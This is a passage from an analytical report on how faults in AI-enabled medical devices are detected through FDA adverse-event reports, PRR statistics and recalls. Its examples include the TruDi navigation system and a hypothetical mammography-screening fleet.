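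Other gaps make the problem worse. The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, so nobody can tell whether those events came before or after an update. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Babic and colleagues also state that 73% of the AI reports lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for all devices, although the counts they print for the AI reports come to 65%.

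Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps in a report. DarioHealth wrote in one case that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that the user had not responded to its repeated attempts to make contact. These users were consumers, but a hospital that has bought a company's software should be much easier to reach.

The FDA and the manufacturer have more information than the public. Reports to the FDA must include the name and address of the person who first reported the event, if known, and hospitals send their reports of deaths and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer usually knows which version each customer runs, or can find out. It is therefore in the best position to notice that ten hospitals have the same problem, but it also has the most to lose from a recall. A hospital that wants to know whether others have seen the same odd misses can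 learn little from the public reports in MAUDE.

### How late do manufacturers report?

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked whether manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline. It compared the date the company said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report, using more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports cover all devices, not only AI.

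Manufacturers submitted 71% of the reports on time, according to *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release for the study. A further 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days, 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The release's opening figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline appears to include those with unusable dates. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, or 16% of those with usable dates, and 1,004 of these late reports concerned deaths.

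Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies may be fairly punctual. But all reports of a fleet-wide fault go through one manufacturer, so if that company is late, they may all be late. In the screening fleet, a six-month delay would mean another 250 misses, if timely reports would have led to a correction. The manufacturers supplied the dates, and the study could not determine why reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

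The researchers suggest that more active FDA enforcement could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive. That seems a practical place to start because a few companies are responsible for so many of the late reports, but it would not help with errors that no one recognizes.

Despite their faults, the reports lead to action. Schneider describes a study of 93 safety communications that the FDA issued about devices from 2011 to 2019. Direct reports from patients, health professionals or manufacturers triggered 44 of them, more than any other source. For moderate- and high-risk devices, the median time from authorization to the warning was ten years. This can overstate how long detection took, because a fault may have begun late in a product's life, but many AI products will have gone through several versions in ten years.

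### Proposals to change the reports

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report on more than individual events. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell the FDA if it had significantly updated the training data or if the conditions in which hospitals used the device had substantially changed. It would also report on performance and check whether similar patients get similar results, partly by comparing them in pairs. They also suggest assessing performance separately for different demographic groups, which could expose a model that meets its overall specification but fails some patients. The FDA would recommend measures and benchmarks in draft guidance and ask the industry for comments.

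A dated record of changes would help an investigator see whether the misses began after an update. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. TPP and Philips both seem to have gone years without knowing about their faults. Babic and colleagues accept that the mix of patients can also change without the manufacturer's knowledge. Reporting on performance is harder still, because it requires verified outcomes, which are mostly in hospitals' records. In the screening fleet, the fault would cause about 125 extra misses in a quarter, and most would still be undiscovered when the next report was due.

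They also say it would be very useful to investigate deaths and serious injuries independently before anyone files a report. This would make the categories more accurate, but the FDA would have to extend the deadlines or accept very hasty investigations. It is probably better to file promptly and correct the report later, as manufacturers already must when they learn more.

Their more radical suggestion is to rely less on event reports. They favor labels, like those on food, that show which patients a developer used to train and test a model, and regular exchanges between manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. A hospital could learn from a label that its patients differ from those in the tests, but not that a model had begun to fail last month.

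Hospitals have asked for a narrower change. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) argued that the existing reporting variables leave out risks specific to AI. It objected that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury or death, and suggested that the agency consider adding variables. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the AHA wants the new variables to capture problems such as algorithmic instability and shifts.

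The obvious objection to new fields is the extra work of filling them in, and the existing ones are often blank already. The AHA itself has been wary of new reporting duties for hospitals. In comments on a different FDA plan, it opposed "a potentially duplicative event reporting structure", according to Citeline's *Hospitals Prefer Existing Mechanisms To Report Device Safety Issues, Says AHA*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have since lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices based on generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument has some merit, since a hospital with a handful of odd cases cannot work out what is wrong with a model. But the makers depend on hospitals to tell them which patients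 turned out to have cancer, so hospitals cannot leave all of the evaluation to them.

Some fields would also be much harder to fill in than others. Software could record its own version number and identifier with every result, and a reporter would only have to copy them. But a radiologist looking at one image cannot tell whether a missed tumor was due to "drift", so a compulsory field for it would mostly collect guesses.

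Some of these changes would not need a new regulation. The AHA's description of three categories is a little too simple, because reports also carry codes for the type of device problem and the effect on the patient, and the FDA can add or modify codes under the existing rules. The FDA could create a code for a model whose accuracy has fallen below its labeling claim, but only someone who had measured the accuracy could use it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals buying such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

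## Can counts of reports reveal a fault?

A sudden rise in the number of reports might show that something has gone wrong with a product, even if single reports lack the details that would connect them. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, 2026) described such a rise for the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations.

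TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Until then the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has received at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

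Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries, and Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. In Integra's view, the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

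### What else could explain the rise?

Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, more than nine times as many. Chance cannot explain this, since four more years at the old rate would have brought about 11 reports. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = procedures × problems per procedure × share of problems reported

Of the factors that affect the number of reports, only the risk to each patient concerns safety. Reuters does not give the number of procedures, and TruDi, a fairly new product, may well have gained users over those years. If surgeons used it three times as often and became three times as likely to report a problem (both figures are invented), reports would rise ninefold with no change in the risk to each patient.

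Some evidence suggests that reporting did increase. When Acclarent recalled one version of the software in September 2023, it asked customers to report any adverse reactions or quality problems. Justice Walker's opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) shows that one of the stroke patients was in court with the company by June 2024. The Reuters article came too late to affect the reports it counted, but it and advertising by injury lawyers will make later counts harder to interpret. One example of this advertising, Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, confuses two TruDi recalls.

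The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Some manufacturers may summarize many malfunctions in a single report, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The agency warns there that the data are not meant for measuring changes in event rates over time, which is how a reader would naturally use the TruDi figures.

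### Was the AI at fault?

The system does not need machine learning to find the tip of an instrument. According to the clearance summary on Innolitics' site, a ring creates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor in the tip. The system calculates the tip's position from that current and matches it to the patient's CT scan. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes the added planning and guidance package that contains the machine learning. The package identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen. It could plausibly contribute to an injury by mislabeling a structure or suggesting a bad path, but a wrong tip position may be unrelated to the machine learning.

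TruDi did have faults that could make it show an instrument in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) reproduce FDA data on two hardware problems.

| Recall began | Units | Problem |
|---|---:|---|
| September 2023 | 141 | Software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place |
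| July 2024 | 265 | Suction instruments were incorrectly calibrated |
| October 2025 | 1,198 | Some combinations of an adapter and a patient tracker might not meet the specified accuracy |

The FDA attributed the 2023 fault to a "software design change" and did not mention machine learning. Another maker, Stryker, had a similar problem with its navigation system. According to the FDA, Stryker wrote to customers in April 2024 because unreleased software on their systems showed instruments in the wrong position. So the rise in TruDi reports may partly reflect real faults, even if Integra is right about the AI.

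The two strokes are also weaker evidence of a fleet-wide fault than two injuries at unconnected hospitals would be, because, according to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations. That does not mean the surgeon was to blame, but it makes a local cause harder to rule out.

To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know how many operations were done under each software version, with the AI features on and off, and how many in each group had serious complications. The same surgeons should appear in both groups, because surgeons who choose the AI features may take on harder cases. If 5 in 1,000 operations normally had a serious complication and the AI doubled that rate (again, invented figures), the study would need about 4,700 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

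Engineers might get an answer sooner from recordings of the injured patients' operations, if the systems kept them. An engineer could replay the sensor data and the scan, see what the screen showed, and check whether the error arose in the tracking, the match to the scan or the machine-learning package.

In a broader count, Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 8% of them, at least 115, mention software, algorithms or programming. Even those need checking. At least 16 reports were about alleged failures of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all, concluded that the device had missed one event, and attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but an outsider with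 only the public reports could not check it.

### How regulators look for a signal

The FDA says it reviews every device report it receives, together with whatever else it knows about the device. These reviews require people who understand the technology. Reuters reported that in early 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists lost their jobs or left the imaging and software unit that had become the agency's main resource on AI safety.

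Drug regulators, who also receive too many reports to rely on reading alone, use statistics to decide where to look first. They usually don't know how many people took a drug, so they ask whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected share usually comes from the rest of the database. One standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

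PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

For a device, *a* is the number of reports that describe the problem in question with the product under study, and *b* is the number of all other reports on that product. For the comparison products, *c* is the number of reports that describe the same problem, and *d* is the number of all their other reports. Here is an invented example for a navigation system:

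| | Wrong position | Any other problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product under study | *a* = 40 | *b* = 60 |
| Other navigation systems | *c* = 100 | *d* = 900 |

Wrong positions make up 40% of the product's reports and 10% of its rivals', so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. *Adverse event profile of five anti head and neck squamous cell carcinoma drugs* applies a common rule that requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 to rule out most chance results. The chi-squared statistic here is about 74, so the product easily qualifies for investigation.

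The ratio avoids one of the difficulties with the TruDi count. If surgeons used the product three times as often, *a* and *b* would both triple and the PRR would stay at 4. But the PRR would rise if a recall letter about wrong positions prompted customers to report that problem in particular, or if the product had fewer complaints of other kinds. So a high PRR only suggests where to look. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that these methods cannot estimate the real risk or show causation.

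The choice of comparison products also affects the PRR. Chen (2026), in *FDA MAUDE adverse event medical device safety trends analysis 2026*, counted 14.4 million device reports from 2020 through 2025, more than half of them on glucose monitors and insulin pumps, which don't track instrument position. If the 1,100 navigation reports in the example were part of a database that size, and all the reports of wrong positions came from navigation systems, the faulty product would have a PRR of about 58,000, but an ordinary navigation system would also have one of more than 10,000.

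Comparing a product with its close rivals solves that problem, but with AI it can hide a fault that the products share. If they all used the same faulty foundation model, the share of reports describing the fault's effects would rise for all of them, and every PRR would stay near 1.

There is evidence that the method helps for medicines. In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested whether applying the PRR to past reports would have led to earlier investigations. Adding it to routine methods did lead to earlier detection, and the researchers recommended using both, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Eudravigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier*. But while patients usually know which drugs they have taken, often nobody tells them which software read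 their scan.

Such comparisons are becoming easier. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) expects device users to get automatic charts, comparisons across products and reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers ten years. New reports should also appear in near real time instead of monthly. The law firm worries that outsiders will misread the data. That concern seems fair, because the new system does not change what companies must report, and a chart of reports per month still doesn't show how many patients the device was used on.

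### Why a missed cancer may leave no trace

All these methods need reports to count. In the hypothetical screening fleet, the fault causes 500 extra missed cancers a year at 100 hospitals. Suppose doctors later recognize 40% of them as misses, attribute 5% of those to the software, and report 10% of those. The number of reports is then

500 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 a year.

The three percentages are assumptions, and real figures are hard to find. The FDA lists under-reporting as a limitation of its data but does not estimate how common it is. The closest evidence is the pooled surveys of health professionals described earlier, which imply that at most about 38% of those who had encountered an adverse event involving a device had ever reported one. The share of events reported is probably lower, because someone who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported.

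Even a report that arrives may not stand out. The model misses 500 cancers a year when it is working normally, and on the same assumptions those misses also produce one report a year on average. The fault therefore raises the average from one report a year to two, but two or more reports would arrive by chance in about a quarter of normal years.

A regulator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have to wait long enough that about nine reports would normally have arrived. An alarm set at 15 reports would then roughly meet both targets. The table shows how long the wait would be under different assumptions.

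| Assumptions | Recognized | Attributed to software | Reported | Extra reports a year | Years to detect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting values | 40% | 5% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| All three halved | 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.125 | 72 |
| All three doubled | 80% | 10% | 20% | 8 | 1.1 |
| Reporting as high as the surveys allow | 40% | 5% | 38% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Doctors suspect the software in half of misses | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10 | 0.9 |

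These times are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the regulator knows the normal number of reports and that hospitals screen the same number of women each year. It also leaves out the year or two before a missed cancer comes to light. With the starting values, the fleet would miss about 4,500 extra cancers in the nine years. Even if hospitals reported every miss they attributed to the software, they would file only 10 extra reports a year.

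The PRR would not help much. Suppose the product also draws 20 reports a year about other problems, such as crashes and slow results, and that missed cancers make up the same share of its rivals' reports as they did of its own before the fault. The fault raises the product's share from 1 in 21 to 2 in 22, which gives a PRR of 1.9. The model is missing twice as many cancers as before, but the ratio stays just below the usual threshold of 2, however long the regulator waits.

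On these assumptions, attribution has the most room for improvement, because 95% of the recognized misses are lost at that step. Urging radiologists to be more suspicious of the software would produce more reports, but many would be about misses that any model would make. Comparing the software's stored results with later diagnoses is more reliable and does not depend on anyone filing a report.

### Errors that people can see

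A surgeon can sometimes tell at once that a navigation system is showing an instrument in the wrong place, for example when the tip touches a known point on the bone but appears elsewhere on the screen. Suppose a fault causes 500 such errors a year, and surgeons notice 90% of them, blame the navigation system for 80% of those, and report 10% of those, the same share as in the missed-cancer example. That produces 36 reports a year instead of one. The reports would probably also stand out more, because a working navigation system should seldom show a large error, whereas a screening model always misses some cancers.

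A manufacturer's representative may be present during an operation. One of the stroke patients says in her lawsuit that an Acclarent representative was observing hers. When a company's employee sees a reportable event, the company's reporting deadline can start without a hospital first recognizing the event and passing it on.

Surgeons do not notice every position error, though. The other patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." If that is right, nothing on the screen warned him. But doctors found out about her stroke soon after the operation, when it was still natural to suspect the equipment. By contrast, a woman whose cancer the software missed may see a different doctor two years later, and that doctor may not know that her hospital used AI.

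Report counts are therefore most useful for faults that start suddenly and cause obvious errors that were rare before, such as a frozen screen, a misplaced instrument or an alarm that staff know should have sounded. They are poor at revealing a fall in a screening model's sensitivity or slightly wrong risk scores like those in the QRISK2 case. A fault present from the start produces no rise in reports, even if its errors are obvious, so a regulator could find it only by comparing the product with competing products that don't have the fault.

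A single detailed report can sometimes be more useful than a count. Reuters found one about Sonio Detect, software that labels structures in prenatal ultrasound images, which alleged that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report does not mention harm to any patient, and the owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue. One report is too few for any of the statistical tests, but anyone with the original images and the same software version could run them again without waiting for a second report. If the labels came out wrong, they would be wrong for those images at every hospital with that version.

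## What do recalls show about how and when faults are found?

A manufacturer that confirms a fault has to decide whether to correct the product and whom to tell. In the United States, many such corrections are recalls, which the FDA publishes. Each recall follows the discovery of a fault, so recalls give some idea of how long discovery takes and whether adverse-event reports come first.

### How a recall works

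FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes two kinds of action. A removal takes the device away for repair or disposal, and a correction repairs, adjusts or relabels it on site. Either is a recall if the device violates the law in a way that would justify legal action by the FDA, so a recalled device may stay where it is.

For software, the correction may be a patch, a changed setting or just a letter. In October 2026 the FDA publicized a letter from Philips about the app for its Lumify portable ultrasound scanners. The app could stop recognizing a scanner and would then not work until the user registered it again, which requires a Wi-Fi or cellular signal that an ambulance might not have. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026) reports eight serious injuries and four deaths, and says the letter recommended updated instructions for use. The fault did not involve AI,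 but a fault in an AI product could lead to the same kind of letter.

Manufacturers make nearly all recall decisions. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%. The report does not break down how manufacturers learned of the problems, and many of these recalls may have begun with a hospital's complaint.

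Depending on manufacturers is risky because they may withhold complaints. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall, and did not pass them on to the FDA. Even when the FDA finds a problem itself, the recall can be slow. GAO reports that an FDA investigator discovered in 2023 that a warming blanket had burned patients. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began its recall that December.

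Under Part 806 of the device regulations, a company has 10 working days to report a correction or removal to the FDA if it began the action to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may pose one. According to eCFR's *Reports and Records*, the company must describe what led to the action, list any injuries and name every customer that received the device. This gives the FDA a list of the whole fleet, which an adverse-event report does not provide. But the 10 days start when the company begins the correction or removal, and Part 806 sets no deadline for the investigation before that.

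The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes:

- Class I: the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm.
- Class III: it is unlikely to cause harm.

Of the recalls GAO examined, 88% were Class II and 9% were Class I. Companies don't have to report corrections that would fall into Class III, but they must keep a record of why they didn't report them. Companies can start a recall before the FDA classifies it. In 2024, the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify Class I recalls.

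### What a patch leaves undone

If the manufacturer runs the software centrally, as Philips did with its heart-monitoring service, it can correct a fault for every customer at once with one change. Hospitals that run their own copies may need days or weeks to test and install an update, but that is still much faster than replacing thousands of hip implants.

A patch changes only future results. Suppose the fault in the hypothetical screening fleet lasts a year before the manufacturer fixes it. All 100 hospitals return to 90% sensitivity, but the model has already missed 500 cancers that it should have flagged. Some of the women with those cancers will have a normal result on file and no reason to come back early.

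To find the missed cancers, the hospitals could run the corrected model on the year's million stored exams. If it flagged 1% that the faulty version had passed (an invented figure), radiologists would reread 10,000 exams, or 100 per hospital, and about one in 20 would contain a cancer. That is a manageable amount of work, but someone has to order and pay for it.

A recall can include such work. eCFR's *General Provisions* defines a correction to include inspection, "including patient monitoring", and an FDA presentation gives the example of extra monitoring for patients with an implanted device. But the manufacturer writes the plan for a recall it initiates, and FDA officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to the plan but cannot require them. If the manufacturer planned only a patch, the FDA would have to either persuade it to have the old exams reread or use powers that the agency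 almost never uses.

The follow-up focuses on customers. The FDA's recall procedures allow a manufacturer to check that all its customers received the notice and acted on it, to check a sample as small as 2%, or to check none. A woman whose mammogram the software read would not normally be on the customer list. FDA staff also told GAO that, because they are short-staffed, they often don't review manufacturers' progress reports or visit customers.

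### Who can switch the model off?

A faulty model may keep running while the manufacturer works on a fix. The manufacturer can suspend a service that it runs itself. The FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and tell hospitals to stop using it, but only if the agency finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. According to GAO, the FDA has used its mandatory recall authority four times since receiving it in 1990, most recently in 1992. The products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

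A hospital can often act sooner if its staff know who is allowed to decide. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding it is safe to restart. A radiologist can disregard a single result, but suspending the tool for everyone usually takes more authority.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) recommends that at least one named person or body outside the team running the tool, such as a safety office or patient group, be able to trigger a formal review. That review could restrict or suspend the tool. This seems sensible because the people who chose a product may be slow to doubt it.

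Switching off a faulty model can also do harm. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers on their own, 90% with the working model and 85% with the faulty one (all invented figures). Switching it off at all 100 hospitals would then cause another 250 missed cancers a year. If an update caused the fault, restoring the previous version would be better, as long as the manufacturer has kept it available. At a hospital where nobody reads the exams the model clears, suspending it could prevent many misses, but the hospital would suddenly need enough radiologists to read everything.

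### How soon do recalls come?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's database in November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI devices. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or losses of function for 44. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of authorization, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

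The risk of a first recall seems to be highest in the first year. The early cluster could partly be an artifact, because a device authorized in early 2024 had no time to have a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls over time, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. That share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

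An early recall can be good news if it means someone found a fault soon after launch. But the faults found in the first year are probably the more obvious ones. In the screening fleet, many of the first missed cancers would still be undiscovered at that point.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorized by the end of August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, with the middle half of recalls between 263 and 1,092 days. If the screening model had been faulty from the first day and was recalled at the median time, the fleet would already have missed about 630 extra cancers.

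The median time to recall, 458 days, does not measure how long faults go undetected. If an update introduces a fault in a product's fourth year and the manufacturer finds it within a week, the time to recall is still about four years. The median also leaves out any faults nobody had found by August 2024, some of which may have existed for years.

The two studies count recalls differently. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so ten recalls of one scanner count as ten events, and one fault in five products counts as at least five. Ren and colleagues measured the time until a device's recall, so they counted each recalled device once. This explains why Lee and colleagues report 182 recalls and Ren and colleagues report 43, but not why Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices, 17 more than Ren and colleagues. Lee and colleagues searched about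 three months later and included 47 more devices, but that difference seems too small to account for the extra 17. The teams probably matched devices to recall records differently.

Neither method measures how many hospitals or patients a fault affected. A recall of a centrally run service with tens of thousands of customers may count as one event, the same as a recall of a few scanners.

### Does clinical validation prevent recalls?

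Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They counted a device as validated if its FDA summary mentioned a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial. Co-author Tinglong Dai told MedTech Dive that the lack of such testing was one of the most important drivers of recalls, and that people don't do it because it isn't required.

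Validation could plausibly prevent recalls by exposing faults before a product goes on sale, but hardware may also explain part of the association. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a substantial share of AI authorizations are for imaging equipment with built-in AI, mostly from a few large manufacturers. A scanner has many parts that can fail, and its maker may have submitted engineering tests instead of a clinical study.

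Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. They also found publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. They suggest investors may be pushing these companies to launch too early, but if they make most of the scanners, hardware could again be part of the explanation.

Ren and colleagues did take hardware into account. Before adjustment, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology product was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, which means the true value has a 95% probability of lying in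 that range, according to the model. The data are therefore compatible with either a considerable benefit or no benefit from clinical studies.

### Did reports come before the recalls?

Ren and colleagues also searched for signs of trouble in MAUDE and in field safety notices, which manufacturers send to European users to tell them about corrective actions. The notices were collected from regulators' websites in 18 European countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

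| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled in the US | Share recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. In Lin and colleagues' smaller set of devices, 26 of the 40 recalled had no adverse-event report. In each study, about a third of the recalled devices had a report in MAUDE. The two samples share many devices, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes a simple error by one team less likely.

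The faults in those 22 devices were found even though neither source had a report about them. Manufacturers may have found some in their own tests and learned of others from customer complaints that they did not have to report to the FDA. Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may also have missed reports that used a different name.

A device that appeared in at least one of the two sources was about ten times as likely to have a recall as one that appeared in neither. But the study counted all reports and notices up to August 2024, including those that came after the recall, so this difference doesn't show that the sources can be used to predict recalls. For example, a manufacturer might discover a fault in its own laboratory and start a recall. The recall letter could then prompt reports to the FDA, as Acclarent's may have done, and the company's European office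 could send out a notice about the same correction. The device would appear in both sources, even though both entries came after the recall.

At most 21 of the 43 recalled devices had an earlier warning in the records Ren and colleagues found, and the true number could be much lower. To learn how often reports come first, researchers would have to compare each report's date with the recall's and check that both concern the same fault. The comparison could still mislead, because a manufacturer may have known about a fault for months before the recall officially began.

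Of the 77 devices that appeared in MAUDE or the European notices, only 16 appeared in both. Some of the others may not have been on sale in both markets. The sources also record different things, since most MAUDE reports describe individual events, while a European notice means the manufacturer has already decided to act. MAUDE contained 14 of the recalled devices, and searching the European notices as well added another seven. An American hospital could learn from a German or French notice, but it would have to know where to look, and the notice might concern a version it does not use.

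The study's estimates are very uncertain because it included so few recalls. With 8 recalls among 16 devices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. After adjustment, devices that appeared only in European notices had 4.28 times the recall rate of devices that appeared in neither source, with a credible interval of 1.01 to 13.10. A device with a European notice about a usage problem and no clinical study had one of the highest estimated chances of a recall within a year, at 49%, but the interval of 10% to 98% is too wide to guide any decision. Ren and colleagues counted a feature as increasing the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly low bar.

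They also conclude that usage problems "most often triggered recalls", which goes further than their data support. They classified the problems described in reports and notices, not the reasons for the recalls. Among the recalled devices, 12 had a usage problem on record, 11 had a software problem and 10 had a problem with the output, so usage problems were only slightly more common than the other two.

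### Which faults do recall counts leave out?

A low recall count, like a low number of adverse-event reports, can mean either that devices are sound or that nobody has found their faults. If two companies sell models with the same weakness and only one checks for it, only that company will issue a recall. A hospital that compared recall counts would then pick the company that didn't check.

Recall counts for AI devices also include many faults unrelated to AI. In Ren and colleagues' data, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of such products, compared with 2% of stand-alone software (14 of 664 devices). Lin and colleagues' examples include a cracked probe handle, a faulty lock that prevented scanning, and lubricating grease that caused marks on images of the head. Software faults were common too, but many concerned lost data, flipped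 images or the wrong patient's scan. The example for only one of the 40 recalled devices describes the software as having "low sensitivity", which is how the fault in the screening fleet would appear.

The recorded causes do little to distinguish these faults. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 recalls of AI devices that came to market through the 510(k) route. The recorded cause was software design in 42% of them, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. Seven recalls (4%) had a cause relating to software changes. "Software design" could mean anything from a bad user interface to a badly trained model, and none of the listed causes mentions training data or drift. A recall of a model that had become less accurate could therefore be hard to recognize in the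 database.

Manufacturers can also correct faults without a recall. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a blood test with a claimed sensitivity of 95%. If the sensitivity falls to 90% and the manufacturer restores it to 95%, that is generally a recall. If the test still meets its claim and the manufacturer raises its sensitivity from 95% to 98%, that is an enhancement, which does not require a report under Part 806.

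The manufacturer can apply this distinction only if it knows the device's current sensitivity. Suppose the screening model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, but the manufacturer has never measured the fall. It then retrains the model on newer images, finds that it does better in tests, and sends it to all 100 hospitals as a routine improvement. This corrects the fault, but the FDA has no recall on file and nobody rereads the old exams. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that were not labeled as recalls, and nobody seems to know how many of those updates corrected a fault.

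The studies also miss the newest products. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counts 331 authorizations in 2025, after both studies had finished collecting data. Some recalls may also remain open long after the devices have been fixed. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of their 182 recall events were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years, but GAO found that the FDA usually takes much longer than its three-month target to close a recall after the manufacturer has finished its work.

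### Should authorizations expire?

A device can currently stay on sale without clinical evidence until someone finds a reason to act against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances lapse if manufacturers do not supply confirming data. Dai suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if a device had no public clinical data, no validation after launch and no proof that it works in practice. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that hospitals renew their permission for important AI tools at fixed intervals and after major changes.

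The main attraction of requiring manufacturers to renew clearance is that they would have to look for errors instead of waiting for reports. The maker of the screening model would have to compare the model's results with later diagnoses, which would reveal the fall to 80%.

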